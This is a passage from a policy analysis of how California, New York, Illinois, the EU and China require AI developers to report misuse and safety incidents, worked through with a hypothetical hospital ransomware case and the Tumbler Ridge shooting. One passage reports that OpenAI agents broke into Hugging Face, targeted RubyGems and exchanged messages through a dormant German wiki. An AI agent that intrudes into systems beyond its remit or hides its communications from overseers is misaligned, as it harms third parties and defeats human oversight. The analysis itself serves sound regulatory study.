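The clause is hard to apply when an attacker writes one instruction and leaves an agent to work through the night. The attacker has directed the attack, but oversight and supervision normally mean watching work as it happens, and intervention means stepping in. An initial order needn't involve any of these, so on this reading the clause covers an attack that a person started, provided that the agent then carried it out largely alone. The committee's explanation gives this reading some support, since it refers to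 models that can operate "with minimal or no human prompting", and minimal prompting still comes from a person. The Legislature's findings also mention AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks from malicious uses and malfunctions.

But SB 53 doesn't define how much oversight is meaningful. It's unclear whether glancing at an agent's progress twice in a night, or approving only the final ransom demand, would qualify. The law also doesn't specify whose oversight matters. If a developer's own monitoring counted, a company that watched its users closely would be less likely to have a reportable incident than one that didn't, which lawmakers almost certainly didn't want. The attacker's supervision makes more sense as the test, but the developer can't observe it directly. The developer may know that an agent worked for six hours without receiving a new message, but not whether anyone was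 reading the screen.

If a criminal orders an attack and leaves an AI agent to carry it out, the attack isn't a control incident under the federal guidance, because the agent is following instructions. It could still be a critical safety incident under California law if the damage were large enough.

### The hospital case under the California test

The table shows how SB 53 applies to the invented group that steals a hospital's records, locks its computers and demands money, assuming that the model doesn't deceive its developer. Such deception could make an earlier stage reportable.

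| Stage | Harm that could count | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | None | No report, even if the group has named the hospital and explained its plan |
| Weaponisation | None | No report, because helping to write a program isn't a cyberattack by the model |
| Delivery | None | No report, even if an agent sends the messages itself |
| Exploitation | The cost of repairing one computer | No report, because the damage is far below $1 billion |
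| Installation | The cost of removing the intruder's program | No report, for the same reason |
| Command and control | The cost of cleaning and checking more systems | No report, for the same reason |
| Theft | Loss of records, in so far as they are property | A report only if the loss exceeds $1 billion and an agent worked without meaningful supervision |
| Locking | Deaths or serious injuries from delayed treatment, and damage to systems | A report only if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or losses exceed $1 billion, and an agent worked without meaningful supervision |
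| Demand and payment | The ransom, on top of earlier losses | A report only if the total exceeds $1 billion and an agent worked without meaningful supervision |

An attack on a single hospital would therefore almost never lead to a mandatory report. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data might count towards the total, but a patient's loss of privacy is hard to treat as a loss of property and even harder to price. Delayed treatment at a large hospital could in principle seriously injure more than 50 people, but doctors would have to establish which serious injuries the delay had caused, and someone would have to tell the developer.

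The result may change if the group attacks many hospitals. Suppose one agent locks the computers of 200 hospitals within a week and each loses $10 million. The losses total $2 billion, twice the threshold. If the campaign is a single incident, the developer has to report it, provided the group didn't meaningfully supervise the agent. If each hospital is a separate incident, the developer needn't report any of them. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident" and has no rule for adding losses together.

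A developer that suspects its model took part has to find out how much harm the campaign caused, whether the model materially contributed, and how closely anyone supervised the model. Its own records may help with the model's contribution and, to a limited extent, with supervision. But it depends on hospitals, insurers, the police or the press to learn the amount of harm, which separates the rare reportable case from all the others.

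The clause on weapons puts the developer in a better position in one respect, because an incident qualifies even if a person directs everything. The developer may have a complete record of the model explaining how to produce a pathogen. But without injuries there is no harm to report, so the developer may hold the strongest evidence for months before it has a duty to report.

### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

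California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, but doesn't define discovery. It might mean when an employee reads about an attack, or later, when investigators confirm that the model was involved. The law doesn't expressly require a developer to investigate a suspicious account. However, large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can face a penalty for not following it. A large developer that commits to active searches in its framework can therefore be penalized for not carrying them out.

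If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the developer to also file the ordinary report with the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

The 24-hour rule applies only when "a critical safety incident" poses the imminent risk, so it isn't a general duty to warn about dangerous users. If a user tells a model that he will attack a clinic tomorrow, the danger may be imminent, but the conversation alone isn't a critical safety incident. The rule would be useful in an outbreak that has already injured more than 50 people and is still spreading, where rapid notice could save others. It could also apply to a deceptive model that had not yet hurt anyone.

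The report itself can be brief. The state's form has to cover:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The developer doesn't have to identify the user, supply the prompts or say how far the attack had got, though it can. It may also amend the report when it learns more, but has no duty to. Requiring so little makes the deadline easier to meet but limits what an investigator can do with the report. For example, another hospital couldn't recognise the same method from a sentence saying only that an AI agent helped to lock hospital computers.

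The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must review every report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state's page for these filings, links to a secure portal for both groups. In principle, a hospital could use the portal to report an attack that the developer had never heard about, though its staff would need some reason to suspect that a frontier model was involved.

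Reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to notify the victims. Confidentiality may encourage developers to describe their weaknesses frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they report what they should.

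The public will instead get an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The state's list of required reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no summary filed as of August 2026. Neither that list nor the portal page gives a count of incident reports received, which would help in judging how the law works in practice.

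A low number in the first summary would be hard to interpret. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that, based on incidents leading laboratories recently disclosed, no damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths had occurred by early November 2026. Developers may therefore have had no catastrophic harm to report, even if they had caught a lot of misuse. Any filings would more likely be about deceptive models or lesser events reported voluntarily.

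SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers before their companies have to. The protection applies to staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred. This could cover someone who believes that a company is ignoring serious weapons-related misuse, but the provision doesn't require them to report it.

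### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Both states use California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its definition of catastrophic risk, including the condition on human oversight, so the hospital case has the same result under all three laws.

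| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
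| First public summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The starting date for Illinois comes from the summary of the bill by BillTrack50.

The change in what triggers the deadline matters more than the shorter time allowed. Suppose that on 1 March the police show a developer convincing evidence that its model carried out a catastrophic attack, and the developer's investigators confirm this on 20 March. In Illinois the report is due on 4 March. In California it is due on 16 March if the police evidence counts as discovery, and on 4 April if discovery means confirmation. New York's law gives two starting points joined by "or", but a developer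 could hardly rely on the later one after it had learned enough to form a reasonable belief.

A reasonable-belief standard leaves less room for delay, but it doesn't make a developer look for evidence, since the reporting period starts only when the developer learns the facts. It also doesn't lower the threshold. The developer must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident "has occurred", which for most misuse means that the catastrophic harm has already happened. The Act's definition is narrower than Capitol News Illinois's description, which said that developers would have to disclose incidents that "could cause harm".

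New York left more room for change than California did. Its new office can make rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements for information after a critical safety incident. It could use these powers to collect the technical detail that the basic report lacks. California's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but its assignment doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Legislature would have to change that definition to lower the reporting threshold.

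The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person is responsible for the harm. Misuse usually involves another person, but that argument concerns blame and doesn't excuse the developer from reporting.

Illinois added a requirement that, from 2028, large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their safety frameworks and related disclosures, including how they say they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The audit requirement refers to the section of the Act on frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor might therefore find that a developer's detection procedures don't work, but not be asked to check each decision not to report an incident.

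### Federal law and pending bills

Congress had not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the state definition of a critical safety incident had no general federal equivalent. Other federal duties, such as the duty to report child sexual abuse material, can still apply in particular cases. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

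Several proposals would change this. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of frontier laboratories twice a year (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In July, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was also before the House. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) suggested that it could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI.

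Anthropic has written its own proposal and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, it would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state laws on incident reporting. Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and their models, and would have to tell the department about any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. Evaluators could therefore have to report before harm occurred, which the state laws rarely require of developers. But periodic reviewers are less likely than a developer's own security staff to catch an attacker at work. Anthropic would itself have to comply with the proposal, and lawmakers may change it substantially.

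Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, recounts an exchange about state AI laws between Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association. Schruers wants one national standard because conflicting state rules are costly, particularly for smaller businesses. Fiefia objects to the proposed Frontier AI Act's three-year ban on state laws because the technology could change a great deal in that time. State rules on incident reporting so far conflict only modestly, because the three laws share a definition and a developer could meet all the ordinary deadlines by reporting within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief. A federal ban would reduce reporting more than these conflicts do if it suspended the state duties without creating an equivalent one.

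California and New York may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer could then satisfy the state's reporting duty by meeting the federal standard, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required comparable independent audits.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory frameworks for managing frontier model risks, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. States may add duties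 in the meantime. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026 that would require AI companies to report incidents.

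## What European and Chinese rules require

A single death can make an incident reportable in the European Union, while California's SB 53 generally requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries before misuse must be reported. In China, a provider must report a user once it discovers that the user is breaking the law through its service, even if no harm has occurred.

### The AI Act's definition of a serious incident

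Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

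The AI Act's definition of a serious incident closely follows the OECD's but leaves out two parts that matter for misuse. It mentions only an incident or a malfunction, not the "use" of a system, and it has no wording that would let a series of small frauds be counted together.

The Act also does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider's technical documentation states. These descriptions fit much misuse poorly, because a model that writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster is performing normally. They fit better when a user defeats a safeguard. If the documentation states that the model refuses to write malware, and a user gets it to write some, the provider would find it hard to deny that the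 model failed to perform as stated.

### The duties in Articles 55 and 73

Two articles of the AI Act use this definition. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they also cite estimates that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

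Article 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Main recipient | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
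| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | At most 15 days after the provider becomes aware, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

Article 55 matters more than Article 73 for misuse, because someone who wants to write malware or defraud pensioners will usually use a general-purpose model. Article 73 can still apply if a criminal manipulates a high-risk system that a company has built on such a model. That company then has its own duty to report, unlike a company in California that only offers another firm's model through an app.

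### Looking for incidents under Commitment 9

Article 55 doesn't specify how a provider should find incidents or what "undue delay" means. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies both. The Code is voluntary, and signing it gives a provider one way to comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign must still report serious incidents under Article 55 but isn't bound by the Code's fixed deadlines.

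Signatories agree to consider various ways to monitor their models after release. They also agree to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They have to tell users, companies that build on their models and other outsiders how to report an incident to the signatory or the authorities.

This goes further than SB 53 and could alert a provider to harm that its own records don't show. If a newspaper reports that the police found a chatbot's instructions on a bomber's phone, a signatory that follows the Code should find the article and check its records. But few victims know which model an attacker used, and the Code doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly a signatory has to search.

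The provider's records may also have gone by then. According to the chapter's tenth recital, evidence from before an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns of it, so providers should start tracking and documenting relevant information earlier. Signatories must keep what they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years. This does not require them to keep every conversation for that long, so a provider may already have deleted an attacker's prompts by the time the police contact it.

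### Contents and deadlines of a report

The initial report has to cover seven points, to the best of the signatory's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's involvement
- what the signatory has done or intends to do in response
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

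Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the inputs that produced the harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They also add patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident. California's form requires much less. An investigator could learn from the later reports how an attacker got a model to help, which might allow other providers to recognise the same approach.

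The deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

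The period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suspecting a causal link to the harm "with reasonable likelihood" is enough, and the signatory doesn't need proof. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances but doesn't define those circumstances.

Suppose an intruder uses a program written by a model to lock a hospital's computers on 1 March, and a patient dies on 3 March because treatment came too late. The model's provider first learns of this on 20 April, when the police send it convincing evidence. It must report the cyberattack by 25 April and the death by 30 April, eight weeks after the patient died. If the hospital has also lost patient records that it can't restore, the provider must report by 22 April, because the Commission's draft lists such a loss as an example of irreversible disruption. The attack would be far too small to report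 under SB 53.

The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, even if the police haven't caught the attacker. The signatory therefore has considerable influence over when the 60 days begin, although a slow response also means more interim reports.

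Signatories may cover several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. This saves paperwork, but it neither allows nor requires them to add up losses that are each too small to report.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, which follows Commitment 9 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which notifying the authority doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but says the principle may not hold in practice.

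### Misuse as an indirect cause

In misuse, a person decides to do harm after the model has produced its output, so the words "directly or indirectly" are important because they allow a causal link to pass through that person's decision. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists real cases of this kind, including a financial scam that took $25.6 million and attacks with explosives that people planned with a model's assistance.

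In its draft on Article 73, the Commission proposes that an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. This test is easier to meet than a test of uplift. Suppose an attacker uses a model to write a program that disables a hospital's computers. He might have been able to write a similar program himself in a month, but the hospital would not then have lost its computers on that day. California's lawmakers, by contrast, excluded information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere.

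The draft also limits causation to a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes incidents that result from a user's wrong and unexpected use. A provider would struggle to call fraud or malware unexpected, because both are such well-known misuses of language models. It could more plausibly argue that a new way of combining several harmless-looking requests was unexpected.

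It is uncertain how far any of this applies to frontier models, because the Commission stated that the same draft does not cover Article 55. The draft's examples of indirect harm also involve people who rely on a faulty output in good faith, such as a doctor who acts on a wrong analysis of a scan, and none involves a criminal who gets the output he wanted.

The Code is clearer, and misuse that leads to serious harm is most likely reportable under it. It covers harm that a model's "involvement" led to, and a model can be involved in a crime while working normally. It defines "use" to include use by people other than the signatory, and its list of reportable harms includes cyberattacks. A provider could object that the Code defers to the AI Act's definitions, and that the Act requires an incident or malfunction of a system. But this reading would exclude many of the attacks that the Code expressly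 lists.

"Involvement" has no lower limit. If a gang extorting a hospital wrote its own malware and used a model only to translate the ransom note, the model was involved in the extortion, but it's debatable whether the translation led to the hospital's losses. A cautious provider might report such cases, and the AI Office would then have to separate them from cases in which the model carried out most of the attack.

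### Attempted misuse

An attempt that harms nobody is generally a near miss, because a serious incident must lead to one of the four results. Signatories have to mention near misses only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident they are already reporting. If a provider catches fifty people seeking help with a pathogen and closes their accounts before any harm results, Commitment 9 doesn't require it to report any of them.

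Cybersecurity is a partial exception. The Code lists a serious breach separately, so an intruder who enters a hospital's network and is caught before locking anything may still have caused a reportable event. Exploitation would then be the earliest reportable stage of the kill chain. That reading is open to dispute, because a breach isn't among the four results in the AI Act.

Misuse that breaches a legal duty to protect fundamental rights might also be reportable, even if it causes no injury or financial loss. The Commission's draft would limit this category to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity. One person using a model to harass a neighbour would probably not qualify.

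The victim of an attack may have to report it before the AI provider does. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, essential and important organisations must report incidents that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption. A hospital might therefore have to tell the authorities about an intruder before any system fails, even if the provider whose model wrote the intrusion program does not yet have to report anything.

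### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned safety and security, including how providers monitor their models once they are on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Their answers could show whether providers search for misuse as the Code requires. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading information, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers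 are insufficient.

The first known disputes over reporting have concerned control incidents at OpenAI. OpenAI reported to the AI Office that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act made this case reportable but may not cover future ones. OpenAI filed no report when outside researchers accused its agents of targeting the software registry RubyGems and trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

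Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. On 7 September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* both treated this as a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that case. The spokesperson's quoted words don't identify the incident, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

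The Next Web also points out that the Code has no obvious deadline for reporting an event without demonstrated harm, such as most misuse that a provider stops early. It identifies another gap, that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. This matters less here because outsiders can normally misuse only released models, unless they steal an unreleased one.

### China's duty to report detected misuse

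In China, detection triggers the duty to report. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Article 14, available in English on CYRILLA, an online collection of digital rights laws, creates two duties.

Article 14 of China's interim measures on generative AI services requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by further training the model), and report the case to the relevant authorities. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act against that use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, reads Article 14 as also requiring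 the provider to report the misuse to the authorities.

Article 14 doesn't require a victim, a minimum loss or a causal link. In the earlier example of the password-stealing program, the provider closed the user's accounts two months before the attack on the hospital. In the EU, the provider wouldn't have had to report anything at that point, but in China it would have had to report the user as soon as it concluded that the activity was illegal. That might have given the authorities two months to find him.

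The provider must decide what is illegal. A security tester with a hospital's permission can ask for the same program as an attacker, and Article 14 sets no standard of proof for distinguishing them. It also doesn't grade offences by severity, so a user who forges a receipt and one who plans to poison a reservoir both qualify for reporting. It sets no deadline in days for the report.

The duty on content is broader still. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document listed by the Emerging Technology Observatory, focuses on 29 types of safety risk and draws on a list of 11 types of illegal and 9 types of "unhealthy" information. Chinese law also prohibits political speech that would be lawful in Europe, so some reports may concern critics of the government. The Future of Life Institute describes the system as a way to enforce rules on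 information, with no direct connection to catastrophic risks.

China has separate rules for cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. They define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and has negative effects on the nation, society and the economy (American Legal Blogger, 2025). Operators have to report certain incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical information infrastructure. An operator may receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported the incident (LexBlog).

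These deadlines are much shorter than the EU's, but they apply to whoever operates the affected network. If a criminal uses a Chinese model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital has to report the break-in. The model's provider would have its own cybersecurity incident only if the attack harmed the provider's systems or data, for instance if the criminal stole model weights. Otherwise, the provider's duty comes from Article 14.

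### Harm and detected illegality as triggers

The table applies the two rules for AI providers to the same events. It assumes that the European provider has signed the Code.

| Event | EU, Commitment 9 | China, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A provider closes a fraudster's account while his letters are still drafts | No report | Report, if the provider concludes that the activity is illegal |
| A fraudster takes $25.6 million from a company with a model's help | Probably a report, within 15 days of learning of the model's role | Report once the provider discovers the fraud, whatever the amount |
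| Someone planning a biological attack poses as a student and asks plausible questions | No report | No report unless the provider recognises the purpose |
| A patient dies after a cyberattack, and nobody connects it to the model | No report | No report |
| A user creates a political post that breaks Chinese law but harms nobody | No report | Report of illegal content |

The European rule doesn't cover most misuse that a provider stops in time. The Chinese rule can cover those cases, but it also applies to petty offences and prohibited speech, and providers will file mistaken reports whenever they misjudge legitimate users. In the earlier example of 50 accounts that obtained a working intrusion program, 42 belonged to people who would not attack anyone. A Chinese provider that couldn't distinguish them from the eight attackers might report all 50. A European provider would report none at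 that point. It would later report only the attacks that caused enough harm and that it could connect to its model.

The number of reports also means something different under each rule. A European provider may have few incidents to report because it catches every attacker during preparation, or because it catches nobody and never learns of the damage, and the AI Office can't tell which from the reports alone. In China, a provider that improves its detection will tend to report more users even if misuse stays constant. A Chinese provider could also keep its total low by searching less, and Article 14 has no equivalent of the Code's commitment to check police reports, the press and incident databases.

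## When developers report to police, child-protection bodies and each other

Outside China, a provider that stops a fraudster or a would-be attacker before anyone is hurt usually has no duty under AI law to tell the authorities. Whether it reports the case depends on its own policies and on older laws about child abuse and private communications.

### From a flagged conversation to a referral

At OpenAI, an automated system flags an account, and a human reviewer decides whether the user broke the usage policies and whether to refer the case to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described this process in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. A provider can respond to misuse in several ways, each requiring different information.

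| Action | What the provider needs to know | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse or interrupt | The request is dangerous | A legitimate user doesn't get an answer |
| Warn the user | The user has broken a rule | A real attacker learns that someone has noticed |
| Ban the account | The violation is serious or repeated | A legitimate user loses access |
| Share indicators with other companies | Technical details that others can match, such as a network address | Several companies may block the same innocent person |
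| Refer to an authority | A reason to expect harm, and some way to find the user | The police may question or search someone who meant no harm |
| Publish | How the misuse worked | Attackers learn what the provider can detect |

A provider can ban an account quickly and without outside help, but it can then no longer monitor the user through that account, and the ban does not restrain them. If the user opens another account, the provider has to recognise them again.

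Companies have been more open about the misuse they stop than about when they would report it. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published accounts of real misuse, but found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level required. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a capability that posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Both commitments concern what a model can do, so a dangerous user of an existing model wouldn't trigger them.

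### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services to report apparent offences involving child sexual abuse material. They must report as soon as reasonably possible once they have "actual knowledge" of facts that point to such an offence. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to apparent child sex trafficking and the enticement of children.

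The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, receives reports through its CyberTipline and makes them available to police in the United States and abroad.

The information the provider needs is usually in the upload, the request or the output, all of which pass through its own systems. It doesn't have to prove the offence, identify the child or know the user's real name. The threshold therefore avoids the main problem with California's critical safety incidents, which usually depend on harm that happens outside the developer's systems.

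The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for illegal material, so a company that never scans uploads will have less to report. Penalties apply only when a provider knowingly and wilfully fails to report. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum is $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one.

American law is strictest in this area, but even here Congress requires providers to report only offences that have apparently happened. If the facts indicate that a violation "may be planned or imminent", a provider may report it but doesn't have to.

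The federal definition of child pornography covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and altered images of an identifiable child. It concerns visual depictions, so a written story would generally fall outside it. A provider could reasonably treat a request for such an image as an apparent violation even if the model refuses, because the underlying offences include attempts.

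According to OpenAI's published figures, it sent about 75,000 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the first half of 2024. Abuse may have grown much less than that, because the count also rises when a service gains users, accepts more image uploads or improves its detection. Anthropic also publishes its count of CyberTipline reports, alongside figures for banned accounts and law enforcement requests.

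### Emergency disclosure under American law

For most other crimes, the main federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, restricts what a provider may tell the authorities. It generally forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' communications. It isn't settled how far the Act applies to chatbot conversations, but a cautious provider would assume that it does.

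Under an emergency exception in section 2702 of Title 18, a provider may disclose the contents of communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so a provider that recognises an emergency and tells nobody hasn't violated the Act, although a victim might still sue it on other grounds.

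The exception suits threats of violence better than other misuse. If a group plans to lock a hospital's computers, patients could die, so the provider can probably tell the FBI. A fraudster's letters to pensioners put nobody in physical danger, so the provider would need another exception to disclose them, such as the user's consent, or have to wait for the police to obtain a warrant or other legal order.

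The emergency exception also allows disclosure only to government bodies, so the provider can't use it to send the attackers' messages to a private hospital. The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local agency. A provider therefore has a less certain legal basis for sending chats directly to a foreign police force, and may prefer to go through an American agency.

These limits help explain why a company might refer only imminent threats. To refer people who merely seemed troubling, it would need a different legal basis for disclosing their conversations.

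### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

The most detailed account of that decision comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. As Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarises it, in June 2025 Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, an automated system flagged them, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that some employees urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it.

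O'Leary's letter confirms the automated flag, the human review and the ban, but not the debate. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that OpenAI banned the account for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities". The company's threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. The company has also said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress unnecessary police involvement can cause.

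The old standard appears to have depended heavily on whether a user discussed a target, a means and a time, but a person can plan a shooting without typing any of these into a chatbot. OpenAI's reviewers could see violent scenarios but not what Van Rootselaar was doing offline. The local police had other information, because they had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms.

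A referral might have led the police to connect the two sets of facts, or it might have added little to what they already knew. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, cautions against assuming that a single report would certainly have prevented the attack.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Once Van Rootselaar's name became public, the company discovered that she had continued to use ChatGPT after her ban through a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed. It reported that account to the police as well.

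### OpenAI's revised referral standard

Solomon summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February 2026. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if the company didn't do so very quickly, according to The Logic. OpenAI sent its letter two days later.

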